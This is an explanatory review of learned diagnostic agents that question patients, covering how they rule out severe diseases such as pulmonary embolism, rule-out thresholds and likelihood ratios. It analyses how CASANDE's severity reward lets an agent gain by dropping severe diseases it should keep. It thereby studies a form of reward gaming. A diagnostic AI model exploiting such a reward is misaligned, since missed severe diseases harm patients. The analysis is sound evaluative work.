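# Safety of learned diagnostic agents that question patients and rule out severe diseases

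## How a learned diagnostic agent questions a patient

A diagnostic agent is a computer program that gathers information about a patient one piece at a time and ends with a diagnosis or a list of possible ones. It starts from the complaint that brought the patient in and asks questions, choosing the next one after each answer, until it stops and gives its result. Each answer about a symptom, a past illness or a risk factor is called a finding. Doctors call their list of possible diseases the differential diagnosis, or differential, and many agents keep one too, usually with a probability for each disease. A *learned* agent learns what order to ask questions in, instead of following one written by a programmer, by training on recorded or simulated patients, sometimes more than a million, whose diseases its developers already know.

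Developers hope that learned diagnostic agents will save doctors time and widen access to care. An agent's most serious error is to rule out a severe disease, one that can soon kill or disable if missed, in a patient who has it. This can happen if the agent never asks the question that would have pointed to the disease, or if it asks but gives the answer too little weight.

### Five questions to one patient

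In this invented example, a 58-year-old woman has had a cough and felt breathless for three days. The agent can diagnose only four diseases: acute bronchitis, asthma, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung that can kill within hours. The table shows the agent's differential after each answer, in made-up percentages.

| Question | Answer | Bronchitis | Asthma | Pneumonia | Embolism |
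|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (complaint only) | | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Did it start with a runny nose or sore throat? | yes | 67 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Have you had a fever? | no | 69 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Do you feel a sharp pain when you breathe in? | yes | 40 | 12 | 23 | 25 |
| Have you had an operation in the last month? | yes | 11 | 4 | 13 | 72 |
| Is one leg swollen or sore? | no | 15 | 5 | 17 | 63 |

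Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, produces each row from the one above it. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with an embolism feel a sharp pain on breathing in, against 35 per cent of those with pneumonia and 5 per cent of those with bronchitis or asthma. Multiplying each disease's probability before the answer by the share of its patients who feel this pain gives about 2.2 for embolism, 2.0 for pneumonia, 3.5 for bronchitis and 1.1 for asthma. These add up to 8.8, and 2.2 is a quarter of that, so the probability of embolism rises from 4 per cent (3.6 before rounding) to 25 per cent. Most learned agents compute the probabilities directly from the findings with a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, instead of applying the formula.

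The agent stops after the fifth answer. It is still far from certain of the diagnosis, but no remaining question would change the probabilities much, and the woman now needs a scan. If it had stopped after the second answer, bronchitis would have ranked first at 69 per cent, and a program that removes every disease below 5 per cent would have left the embolism off its list. The first two answers were true and the agent interpreted them correctly, but it had not yet asked about the pain or the operation.

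### State, actions, reward, policy and classifier

Researchers treat the interview as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects the information available for the next. They usually formalize it as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) use this approach for an agent named CASANDE in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*.

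The *state* is the information available to the agent at each point, which consists of the patient's age and sex and the findings so far. For a yes-or-no question, CASANDE's state holds 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for a question not yet asked. Separating "no" from "not yet asked" matters for safety because a patient who denies chest pain has given a reason to think an embolism less likely, while a patient who was never asked about it has not. A bare list of symptoms would omit chest pain in both cases.

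The agent's *actions* are the questions it can ask, plus an exit action that stops the interview and gives its result. CASANDE can ask about 223 findings, so it has 224 actions. It can ask each question only once, and the interview lasts at most 30 turns.

The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action during training, which aims to increase the sum of these numbers. *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis with Real-World Data* (Muyama, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple reward for an agent that tries to identify the type of a patient's anaemia by requesting items from the record, mostly laboratory values. The agent receives +1 for a correct diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 1/(2*n*) for each item it requests, where *n* is the number of items available. With eleven items available, it loses 1/22, or about 0.045, per request. If the agent's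 leading diagnosis is right with probability *p*, stopping at once gives an average reward of 2*p* − 1. Requesting one last item before stopping therefore increases the average total only if it raises *p* by more than 1/44, about 2.3 percentage points. The penalty for a wrong diagnosis is the same whichever disease the patient has, so this reward gives the agent no special reason to ask about a rare and deadly one.

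The agent's *policy* picks the next action from the state, and its *classifier* turns the state into a differential. Early agents had no separate classifier; they treated naming a disease as another action, alongside asking questions. Yuan and Yu (2021), in *Efficient Symptom Inquiring and Diagnosis via Adaptive Alignment of Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this enlarges the space the agent has to search and harms both the questioning and the diagnosis. CASANDE also separates the two tasks. A policy does not have to be learned. Fansi Tchango and colleagues compared their agent with a method by Guan and Baral that calculates, for each remaining question, how far the answer is likely to shift the differential. The method asks the question with the largest expected shift and stops when no expected shift is large enough.

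### Training and testing

Most agents built before language models became dominant learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The agent questions a practice patient and receives a reward after each action, but is never told which question it should have asked. Over many interviews it learns estimates, called Q-values, of the total reward that each action will bring from a given state onwards. If action *a* in state *s* earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, training moves the estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the new state multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, set γ at 0.9 and had their agent act at random one time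 in ten during training, so that it would try questions it might otherwise never ask. At that discount, a reward five turns away is multiplied by 0.59, which favours short interviews even without a penalty for each question. Their practice patient was a program that looked up each symptom in a real child's record and answered true, false or, if the record did not mention the symptom, not sure.

Developers divide their cases into training, validation and test sets. The agent practises on the training set, and the developers use the validation set to compare versions of the agent and choose settings, such as when to stop training. They use the test set for neither step, because a version chosen for doing well on certain cases will look better on those cases than on new ones. Fansi Tchango and colleagues had more than a million simulated patients for training and about 140,000 each for validation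 and testing. Liu and colleagues had 710 records, 568 for training and 142 for testing, and no validation set. Even a test set kept separate in this way measures accuracy only on patients from the same source. The anaemia agents of Muyama and colleagues were right about 99 per cent of the time on simulated test patients, but their best agent was right 77 per cent of the time on test patients from a Paris hospital, even after further training on the hospital's own records.

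### From naming one disease to ordering tests

*Scalable Online Disease Diagnosis via Multi-Model-Fused Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Tang and colleagues with first modeling the interview as a Markov decision process. According to Yuan and Yu, Tang and colleagues' 2016 symptom checker divided diseases and symptoms among eleven parts of the body, with an agent trained for each part.

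Later agents build on work from 2018 by Liu and colleagues, who used records from a Chinese website where parents consult paediatricians, limited to four illnesses and 67 symptoms. The agent gained 44 points for success and lost 22 for failure and one for every turn. It named the right illness in 65 per cent of simulated conversations, after about five turns, while a program with handwritten rules did so in 23 per cent, after 17 turns. A conventional classifier scored 59 per cent using only the parents' opening message and 71 per cent using every symptom in the record, so questioning closed about half of that gap. The agent could name only infantile diarrhoea, functional dyspepsia, upper respiratory infection and bronchitis, so it would have given a child with meningitis one of those four diagnoses.

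Researchers in these years shared the aim of reaching a diagnosis quickly. *REFUEL* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2018) steered its agent towards questions that the patient would probably answer with yes, so that it would identify the disease sooner. This can conflict with safety, since ruling out a severe disease often takes questions whose answer is no. *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a master program to control several symptom checkers and a disease classifier, so that the agent could handle longer lists of symptoms. *Diaformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced reinforcement learning with a network trained to generate the sequence of symptoms to ask about, much as a language model generates words. *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (2022) scored agents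 on the same measures used throughout this period: the share of hidden symptoms they found, the accuracy of the one disease they named and the number of turns they took.

In 2022, Fansi Tchango and colleagues moved away from the aim of naming one disease. They argued that an interview without examination or tests often cannot settle on a single disease, and that doctors consider several and pursue the severe ones even when these are unlikely. They trained CASANDE to reproduce the full differential, the list of possible diseases that the dataset treats as correct for the patient, and added rewards for how it handled severe diseases. They also retrained older agents to produce a differential. Yuan and Yu's agent asked roughly seven questions when trained to name one disease and roughly 26 when trained to produce a differential. Diaformer and CASANDE asked between 18 and 20 in both cases, so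 the short interviews of earlier agents were due partly to the training target and partly to the agents' design.

Since 2025 the leading diagnostic agents have been language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, which can ask any question in plain words and also order tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into interviews. The agent sees two or three sentences about the patient and may then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and releases a finding only when the agent asks for it. The paper also introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which a single model plays five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests of little value. The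 model learned medicine from text but was not trained on this task, so it follows written instructions on how to question the patient. The study appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the researchers said the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

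Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model for the task on hospital records of four abdominal diseases. One part of their agent states the most likely disease and a confidence *c*, and the other decides whether to order another test or stop. Before scaling, the reward for the stated confidence is log *c* when the hypothesis is right and log(1 − *c*) when it is wrong. The penalty for an error is therefore 2.3 at 90 per cent confidence but only 0.9 at 60 per cent, and the agent does best when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Both this agent and MAI-DxO end by giving a single diagnosis, as the agents of 2018 did, so the result does not show when a severe disease was a close second.

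### Who reads the result

The harm from wrongly dismissing a disease depends on who acts on the agent's output. Fansi Tchango and colleagues designed CASANDE for a doctor, who reviews the questions, answers and differential before deciding. They warned that someone might instead pass such predictions to patients as final advice. If the agent wrongly dismisses the embolism of the woman in the example, a reviewing doctor can still add it back to the differential, order a scan or ask about the operation. This protection is incomplete because the doctor starts from findings that the agent chose to collect, and a short list can draw attention away from what is missing. A patient who reads the same list alone may decide not to see anyone, and then nobody else would have a chance to catch the mistake.

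In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's language-model agent AMIE questioned 100 patients of a Boston clinic up to five days before an urgent appointment. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. AMIE told the patients which diagnoses were possible, so that they could discuss them with their doctor. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it. The doctor at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

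Clinicians who receive an agent's transcript may not read it. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that 98 patients completed both the chat and the visit. Clinicians returned a questionnaire for 60 of them, and in 44 of those cases they had read AMIE's report beforehand. For the other 54 visits, there is no evidence that anyone reviewed the agent's reasoning before the appointment. In the same account, one clinician rated a conversation as somewhat harmful because mentioning lymphoma as a possibility might have frightened the patient. A patient may see bad news in a long list of severe but unlikely diseases that a doctor can read as things to check, so an agent that speaks to patients directly cannot make itself safe just by leaving every severe disease on the list.

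## What it means to rule out a severe disease

An agent has to remove some diseases from its list, because a list of every possible disease does not help a doctor. Removing a disease can be safe or unsafe depending on the reason, which the finished list does not include. If pulmonary embolism is missing, the agent may have had good evidence against it, or it may have been unable to name it at all.

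### Four reasons a disease can be missing

The disease may not be among those the agent can consider. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulated patients from which CASANDE learned. A commercial diagnosis program that covers 440 diseases produced each patient's reference differential, the list of diseases and probabilities treated as correct. The researchers kept only 49 of the diseases, all from a group linked to cough, sore throat or trouble breathing. When the program listed a disease outside the 49, they deleted it and scaled up the probabilities of the others. On average, they deleted 1.78 diseases per patient, which together held about a tenth of the probability. An agent trained on these lists gives the deleted diseases no probability, although nothing the patient said counts against them. A doctor who reviewed 20 of CASANDE's interviews for Fansi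 Tchango and colleagues could not fully judge its predictions, because he considers many more than 49 diseases.

An agent may also be able to name a disease without investigating it. One simulated patient in DDXPlus is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain, whose true illness is a collapsed lung. The top diagnoses in her reference differential are unstable angina (26 per cent), stable angina (20 per cent) and a possible heart attack (16 per cent), while the collapsed lung gets 6 per cent. A doctor commenting on the case said that a program judged only on naming the true disease would leave out key questions about her heart. Such a program could correctly name the collapsed lung without asking anything relevant to a heart attack.

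A disease may also be missing from the agent's list because the agent considered it and its probability fell below a cut-off. CASANDE's developers, for instance, remove everything at or below 1 per cent to keep lists short. A disease can fall that far just because another has become more probable. In the invented case of the 58-year-old woman, her runny nose or sore throat lowered the probability of embolism from 10 per cent to 3, because bronchitis explains those symptoms better. The calculation assumed that she had exactly one of four diseases. Real patients can have both a cold and a blood clot, so the cold is much weaker evidence against the clot than that fall suggests.

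Finally, the patient's findings may count against the disease, because people who have it would seldom give those answers. This is the only case that counts as ruling out in the clinical sense, and only if the findings are strong enough. The reference differentials in DDXPlus do not cleanly distinguish it from cases where the disease falls below the cut-off. Fansi Tchango and colleagues guarantee that each differential takes account of all the patient's relevant positive findings, but they do not guarantee this for the negative ones. They add that doctors cannot safely rule out some diseases without a medical examination.

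### How much a "no" lowers the probability

Doctors weigh a finding by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding divided by the share of patients without the disease who have it. Suppose 60 per cent of patients with an embolism feel a sharp pain when they breathe in, and 25 per cent of similar patients without one do. A "yes" to a question about this pain has a ratio of 60/25, or 2.4. A "no" has a ratio of 40/75, or 0.53, because 40 per cent of patients with an embolism and 75 per cent of the others feel no such pain. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the disease, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio close to 1 hardly changes it.

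The ratio multiplies the odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. A disease with a probability of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If the patient denies three symptoms, and those answers have ratios of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the combined ratio is 0.504 and the odds fall to 0.056. The probability is then 5.3 per cent, still about half of what it was at the start.

To lower the probability of the same disease to 1 per cent, the odds have to fall to 1 to 99, which takes a combined ratio of about 0.09. Eleven answers with a ratio of 0.8 each would be enough. A single finding would also be enough if it were eleven times as common in patients without the disease as in patients with it, but symptoms rarely differ that much between the two groups. A "no" is strong evidence against the disease only when nearly everyone with the disease would have said yes.

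Multiplying ratios also assumes that the answers are independent, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. A person who is not breathless will always deny sudden breathlessness too. An agent that multiplies the ratios for both answers counts one fact twice and becomes too confident that the disease is absent.

### Whether questions alone can rule out a pulmonary embolism

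*The value of clinical features in the diagnosis of acute pulmonary embolism* (West, Goodacre and Sampson, 2007) pooled 18 studies of 5,997 patients with suspected embolism. The table gives the review's ratios for features a patient could report. The ratios for the presence and absence of sudden breathlessness come from the review's abstract, and the rest are reproduced in thedrcrow's *What are the clinical predictors of PE*.

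| Finding | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden breathlessness | 1.83 | 0.43 |
| Any breathlessness | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| Chest pain | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Recent surgery | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| Active cancer | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| Coughing up blood | 1.62 | 0.98 |
| Earlier blood clot in a vein | 1.47 | 0.94 |

If a patient with a 10 per cent probability of an embolism has not become suddenly breathless and denies chest pain, surgery, cancer, coughing blood and earlier clots, the combined ratio is about 0.33 and the probability falls to 3.5 per cent. Almost all of that fall comes from the answer about breathlessness. Asking about a swollen or painful leg would add little, because the ratios for a "no" are also close to 1. With these answers, only a patient who started at about 3 per cent or lower would end below 1 per cent. The woman in the invented example was breathless, so she could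 not have given the answer that lowers the probability most.

These figures are rough because the pooled studies disagreed widely, and West and colleagues advise caution with the estimates. Doctors also already suspected a clot in these patients, and on average 38 per cent of the scans found one, so the ratios may differ among people who consult an agent about an ordinary cough. Still, West and colleagues concluded that no single feature can rule an embolism in or out without further testing, and the arithmetic suggests that a whole set of negative answers often cannot rule it out either.

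Doctors do only slightly better when they examine the patient and combine their findings. *Clinical decision rules for excluding pulmonary embolism* pooled 52 studies with 55,268 patients. Doctors' unaided judgement caught 85 per cent of emboli and cleared 51 per cent of patients without one. The Wells rule, a points score, caught 84 per cent and cleared 58 per cent when doctors counted a score below 2 as low. The negative ratio, which is the share of emboli missed divided by the share of other patients cleared, is 0.29 for judgement and 0.28 for the score. A negative result from either would lower a patient's probability of embolism from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

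The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC) come closer. They clear a patient who has none of eight warning signs, such as leg swelling, recent surgery or coughing up blood. According to *Recent advances in understanding, diagnosing and treating venous thrombosis*, PERC flags 97 per cent of patients who have an embolism and clears 22 per cent of those who don't. That gives a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.14, which is enough to lower a patient's probability of embolism from 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent. But an agent cannot learn two of the eight items, heart rate and oxygen saturation, by conversation unless the patient has a device to measure them. Doctors may use the rule only for patients they already think are unlikely to have an embolism, and most patients without an embolism still fail it and go on to further tests.

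Chest pain presents the same difficulty. *Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019) reports that as few as 10 per cent of emergency patients with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. *Utility of the history and physical examination* concludes that questions and an examination cannot bring that risk below 1 per cent, and that doctors also need an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. An agent that can only ask questions may therefore lower suspicion of an embolism or heart attack, but it can seldom rule one out.

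### The rule-out threshold

How improbable a disease must be before a doctor or agent stops pursuing it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *B* be the benefit of catching the disease in a patient who has it, and *C* the harm of a needless investigation in a patient who does not, both in the same unit, such as days of healthy life. If the disease has probability *p*, investigating brings an average gain of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is zero at

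*p\** = *C*/(*C* + *B*),

which is the rule-out threshold. Above it the patient gains on average from further investigation, and below it the patient loses. If catching the disease is worth 19 needless investigations, *B* = 19*C* and the threshold is 5 per cent. If it is worth 199, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. An agent that drops every disease at 1 per cent behaves as if each were worth exactly 99 needless investigations, whether it is a sore throat or a blood clot in the lung.

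The physicians Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975, with a single threshold above which a doctor should treat and below which they should not. They added the option to test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a lower "testing" threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and acts on the result.

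The rule-out threshold corresponds to the testing threshold, with *C* and *B* accounting for the test's harms and errors. *C* is the harm of the test plus the harm of treating healthy patients who test positive. *B* is the benefit of treatment multiplied by the share of cases the test detects, minus the harm of the test. A riskier or less accurate test therefore raises the threshold, so the same disease can be worth pursuing in a hospital with a good scanner but not in one without.

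Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the model leads to too little testing because it treats a test as either positive or negative, with fixed accuracy. Many tests return a number, and the best cutoff for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test. If Mungan is right, the true threshold is lower than the calculated one.

A rough calculation for pulmonary embolism shows how strongly the threshold depends on *C*, the harm of a needless scan. *A cross-sectional analysis of four common clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* gives a death rate of 30 per cent without treatment and 8 per cent with it, so catching 100 typical cases would prevent about 22 deaths. If we assume that a needless scan does as much harm as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the threshold is 0.45 per cent. If it does five times as much harm, the threshold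 is 2.2 per cent.

### The risk that emergency physicians accept

Doctors seldom write down *B* and *C*, but surveys have asked them how many misses they would accept. Their answers can be misread because "miss rate" has two meanings. For a diagnostic agent, it is the share of patients with a severe disease whose disease the agent misses. Emergency physicians often mean the share of patients they send home who turn out to have the disease or suffer a serious event.

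The two figures can differ widely, as they do in *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026), which calculated four risk scores from the answers that patients with chest pain gave to a computer's questions. The scores missed 3 to 9 per cent of the patients who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. Only 0.7 to 1.5 per cent of the patients classed as low risk had such an event, because most people with chest pain do not. Two of the four scores met the usual limit of 1 per cent, but the numbers were small enough that the true risk could be above it.

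The risk among patients sent home can be compared with *p\**, since both are probabilities of disease in someone whom nobody is investigating further. But the risk among patients sent home is an average. If a doctor sends home only patients whose risk is below a threshold, their average risk will be lower than the threshold, so an average of 1 per cent implies that the doctor accepted a higher risk for some of them.

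In 2018 the American College of Emergency Physicians said that a 1 to 2 per cent risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days was acceptable. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked people at an emergency medicine conference what risk they would accept when sending home a patient with chest pain. Of the 126 respondents, 31 per cent were comfortable with the college's figure, and half would accept only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. By the formula, catching one event is worth 49 needless investigations at a threshold of 2 per cent and 9,999 at 0.01 per cent. The survey was small and the respondents chose to take part, but a 2018 survey at the same conference gave much the same result.

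Other doctors gave higher figures. MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain* reports that experienced emergency physicians at two Boston hospitals put the limit between 1 and 5 per cent, with a narrow majority choosing 1 to 2. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports that Dutch general practitioners aim for 0.1 to 1 per cent and also want to limit needless referrals. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites an analysis by Kline and colleagues that found 2 per cent might be acceptable, given the harm that further tests do.

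The strictest of these demands go beyond what standard care achieves. HEART is a widely used score that combines the patient's history, an electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* cites a review of more than 11,000 patients in which 1.6 per cent of those with a low score had a major event. That is at least 16 times the risk that half of the clinicians in the survey by Samuels and colleagues would accept. Many major events are also less serious than the name suggests. In one study that Samuels and colleagues cite, 58 per cent were procedures to restore blood flow, and the rest were deaths or heart attacks.

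Some of the demand for very low risk comes from fear of lawsuits. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), physicians said they would not have admitted the patient in 29 per cent of cases if there had been an agreed miss rate of 1 to 2 per cent. Part of their *C* and *B* therefore concerned the doctor rather than the patient. An agent trained on doctors' past decisions about when to stop would learn that part too.

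For embolism, *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* (2026) treats a false-negative rate below 2 per cent as low enough to stop testing. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* reports a trial of PERC on 1,427 patients, 8 per cent of whom had a clot although their doctors had little suspicion of one. PERC's false-negative rate was 1.4 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.2. A threshold of 2 per cent looks high for a disease that kills 30 per cent of untreated patients. If *B* is 22 deaths prevented per 100 cases, the threshold implies that a needless work-up does as much harm as a 1 in 220 chance of death. A likelier explanation is that the clots missed in patients who seem well are mostly milder than those behind the 30 per cent figure, so *B* is smaller for them.

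### Three cases that break a fixed cut-off

Suppose a patient has a 0.9 per cent chance of an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery that can kill within hours. A program with a cut-off of 1 per cent would rule the disease out. *A decision analysis to determine a testing threshold for computed tomographic angiography* (2013) puts the threshold for a CT scan, when the alternative is no test, at 0.03 per cent, a thirtieth of this patient's risk. By the formula, catching one dissection is worth about 3,300 needless scans. The researchers still advise against scanning everyone, because only about 0.05 per cent of emergency patients with suspicious symptoms have a dissection and a blood test called D-dimer is often the better first step. They suggest considering a scan when the risk is above a threshold that ranges from 0.3 to 2.1 per cent, depending on the patient's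 age. At 0.9 per cent, it would be a mistake to rule out the disease without either a scan or a blood test.

Now suppose that ten severe diseases each have a probability of 0.9 per cent. The same program deletes all ten, although the patient has about a 9 per cent chance of having one of them. Once the remaining probabilities are scaled up to 100 per cent, the list no longer shows that risk. Judging each disease separately makes sense only if each needs its own investigation. If one scan, or a night under observation, would reveal any of the ten, the patient bears the harm *C* once, and the doctor should compare the combined 9 per cent with the threshold. The same applies to an agent that advises whether to see a doctor at all, since one visit can serve for every disease on the list. Such an agent would need to keep a running total of the probabilities of the severe diseases it has dropped.

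In the remaining case, only a blood test can exclude the disease. Every question about it has a ratio close to 1, so the patient's answers barely change the probability. If the probability is above the threshold, the agent cannot rule the disease out however many questions it asks, and it should report "not excluded, needs a blood test". If the probability is below the threshold, the agent may reasonably drop the disease because it is rare in such patients. That judgement depends on how accurate the starting probability is. The reference differentials in DDXPlus are a poor guide to it, because Fansi Tchango and colleagues obtained their probabilities by rescaling the diagnosis program's scores to add up to one, so a disease listed at 1 per cent does not necessarily occur in one such patient in a hundred.

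### The harm of trying to exclude everything

A doctor might object, with good evidence, that all this leads to endless testing, which also injures people. A CT scan for embolism exposes the patient to radiation and to a contrast dye that can damage the kidneys or cause an allergic reaction. The 2026 emergency guideline links years of growing overuse of scans and laboratory tests to a rise in diagnoses of small, low-risk clots, with little effect on deaths. Samuels and colleagues cite a finding that 4 per cent of hospital patients caught at least one infection during their stay, so a night of observation for low-risk chest pain also carries risk. *A cross-sectional analysis of four common clinical decision rules for pulmonary embolism* estimates that doctors could avoid 35 per cent of needless scans, but would miss an embolism in 1 to 2 per cent of the patients judged unlikely to have one.

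The threshold already includes these harms. If scans are twice as harmful as doctors thought, a threshold of 0.5 per cent rises to about 1 per cent. If many of the clots that scans find are harmless, *B* shrinks, which also raises the threshold. The objection therefore refutes a policy of pursuing every disease until its probability is zero, but it does not support a cut-off that ignores severity. It also applies mainly to scans and admissions. The threshold for dissection drops from 0.03 to 0.013 per cent when the next step is a blood test instead of a scan, and asking a question does less harm than either.

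Questions still have a downside, because an answer can lead to a scan. If a patient with a 1.5 per cent chance of embolism reports recent surgery, the chance rises to about 2.4 per cent, which would cross a threshold of 2 per cent. If the threshold is right, that patient should have the scan, so the dispute is over what *B* and *C* should be. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original model for leaving out the values of the person who has to decide. One patient may accept a small risk of death to avoid a night in hospital, and another may want every test available, but a developer who builds in a single threshold makes that choice for both of them.

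## How rewards teach an agent to dismiss severe diseases

Developers of learned agents rarely set the benefit *B* and the harm *C* that determine a rule-out threshold. The agent learns from its training rewards when to rule out a disease, and those rewards imply a threshold even if nobody chose one.

Although CASANDE dates from 2022, it is the clearest example to work through. Fansi Tchango and colleagues tried to build a doctor's concern with severe diseases into its reward and published the formulas and weights, so anyone can calculate what the agent gains or loses by dropping a disease.

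### What CASANDE earns for a "yes" and a "no"

CASANDE loses 0.5 in reward for each question it asks and gains 2 if the answer is "yes", for a net gain of 1.5 on a "yes" and a net loss of 0.5 on a "no". On these rewards alone, a question is worth asking only if the chance of a "yes" is above 25 per cent. The chance is often much lower for questions that could exclude a severe disease. In the invented case of the 58-year-old woman, the chance that she would report a sharp pain on breathing in was about 9 per cent when the agent asked, so the agent would lose 0.32 on average by asking.

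Fansi Tchango and colleagues knew that doctors need negative answers to exclude severe diseases, but they did not reward the agent for collecting them because they could not tell which ones matter. Instead, they added four rewards that depend on how the differential diagnosis changes.

| Term | What it depends on | Size after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Question cost | every question | −0.5 |
| Positive finding | a "yes" | +2 |
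| Exploration | how much an answer changes the differential, mainly early on | up to 12 × the change |
| Confirmation | how much closer the differential moves to the reference, mainly later | up to 1 × the improvement |
| Severity | severe diseases correctly off the agent's list | about +0.7 for each one removed |
| Classification | quality of the final differential | −cross-entropy, plus 0 to 1 for relevant severe diseases kept |

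The exploration reward measures change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two differentials are identical and about 0.69 when they have no disease in common. The reward's weight falls by half around the fifth question and almost to zero by the tenth. When the woman reported the sharp pain, her probability of embolism rose from 4 to 25 per cent, a divergence of 0.095, which would earn CASANDE about 1. When she said that her leg was neither swollen nor sore, the probability fell from 72 to 63 per cent, and the reward would be under 0.04, far less than the penalty for asking the question. The direction of the change does not affect the reward, so an answer that wrongly moves a severe disease down the list earns as much as one that correctly moves a severe disease up, if the changes are equally large.

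The confirmation reward takes over around the tenth question. The agent earns it when cross-entropy falls, which means its probabilities fit the reference differential better. Cross-entropy is the sum, over all diseases, of the reference probability times the logarithm of the agent's probability, with the sign reversed.

### The severity reward in numbers

The severity reward depends on how many severe diseases the agent has correctly excluded, meaning those with a probability below 1 per cent in both the agent's differential and the reference differential. When this count changes from *n* to *m* in one turn, the agent receives 0.75 × (0.99*m* − *n*), where 0.75 is the weight of this reward and 0.99 is the discount on future rewards.

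If the count goes from 3 to 5, the agent receives 0.75 × (0.99 × 5 − 3), or about 1.46. If a later answer puts both diseases back on the list, the agent loses about 1.52. If the answer that removed those two diseases also removed a third severe disease that belongs in the reference differential, the count would still go from 3 to 5, because it never included the third disease. The agent would still receive 1.46, so this term does not penalize it for dropping that disease.

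During training, the agent gains when it removes a disease correctly and loses nothing when it removes one wrongly. Removing a disease that has a 50 per cent chance of belonging on the list still gains about 0.36 on average. In the threshold formula, having no penalty for wrong removals is the same as setting *B* to zero, which gives a threshold of 100 per cent. Only the other rewards can make the agent keep a severe disease on its list.

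The 1 per cent cut-off also distorts the reward. The agent earns the full reward of about 0.7 for lowering a severe disease's probability from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent, although the patient's risk has hardly changed, but earns nothing from this term for lowering it from 40 to 2 per cent.

The severity reward trains the policy, which chooses questions, while the classifier learns its probabilities by comparing its final differential with the reference. The two share part of their network, so the separation is incomplete. The policy cannot simply delete severe diseases to collect the reward, so it has to find questions whose answers lead the classifier to drop them. It can ask about the severe disease itself, or about a common illness that would explain the symptoms, as the question about a runny nose or sore throat did for the woman. If the answer about a common illness lowers the probability of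 a severe disease below 1 per cent, and that disease is absent from the reference, the agent earns the same reward as for a direct question.

A 1999 proof that certain added rewards are harmless does not cover the severity reward. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding a term of the form γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is any score for a state, does not change which policy is best. The severity reward looks like such a term, with the count of correct exclusions as Φ. But the proof relies on the accumulated score being subtracted when the episode ends, so that the extra rewards cancel out. CASANDE's developers switch the severity reward off at the last step, so the agent keeps what it has earned. The discount also favours earning the reward early, since a reward at the third question is worth about 13 per cent more than the same reward at the fifteenth.

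### What it costs to drop the wrong disease

When the agent stops, it receives a classification reward that penalises dropping a candidate disease in two ways. The reward includes the share of severe diseases in the reference differential that the agent has kept, and it subtracts the cross-entropy.

Suppose the reference differential contains four severe diseases and gives one of them 6 per cent. The agent's final differential is the same except that it gives this disease 0.9 per cent and spreads the difference over the others in proportion. The share of severe diseases kept falls from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the reward by 0.25. The cross-entropy rises by 0.06. If the drop comes late in the interview, the confirmation reward also falls by up to 0.06. The error therefore lowers the total reward by less than 0.4, while one correct exclusion adds about 0.7, so a question that removes one severe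 disease correctly and another wrongly would still increase the agent's reward.

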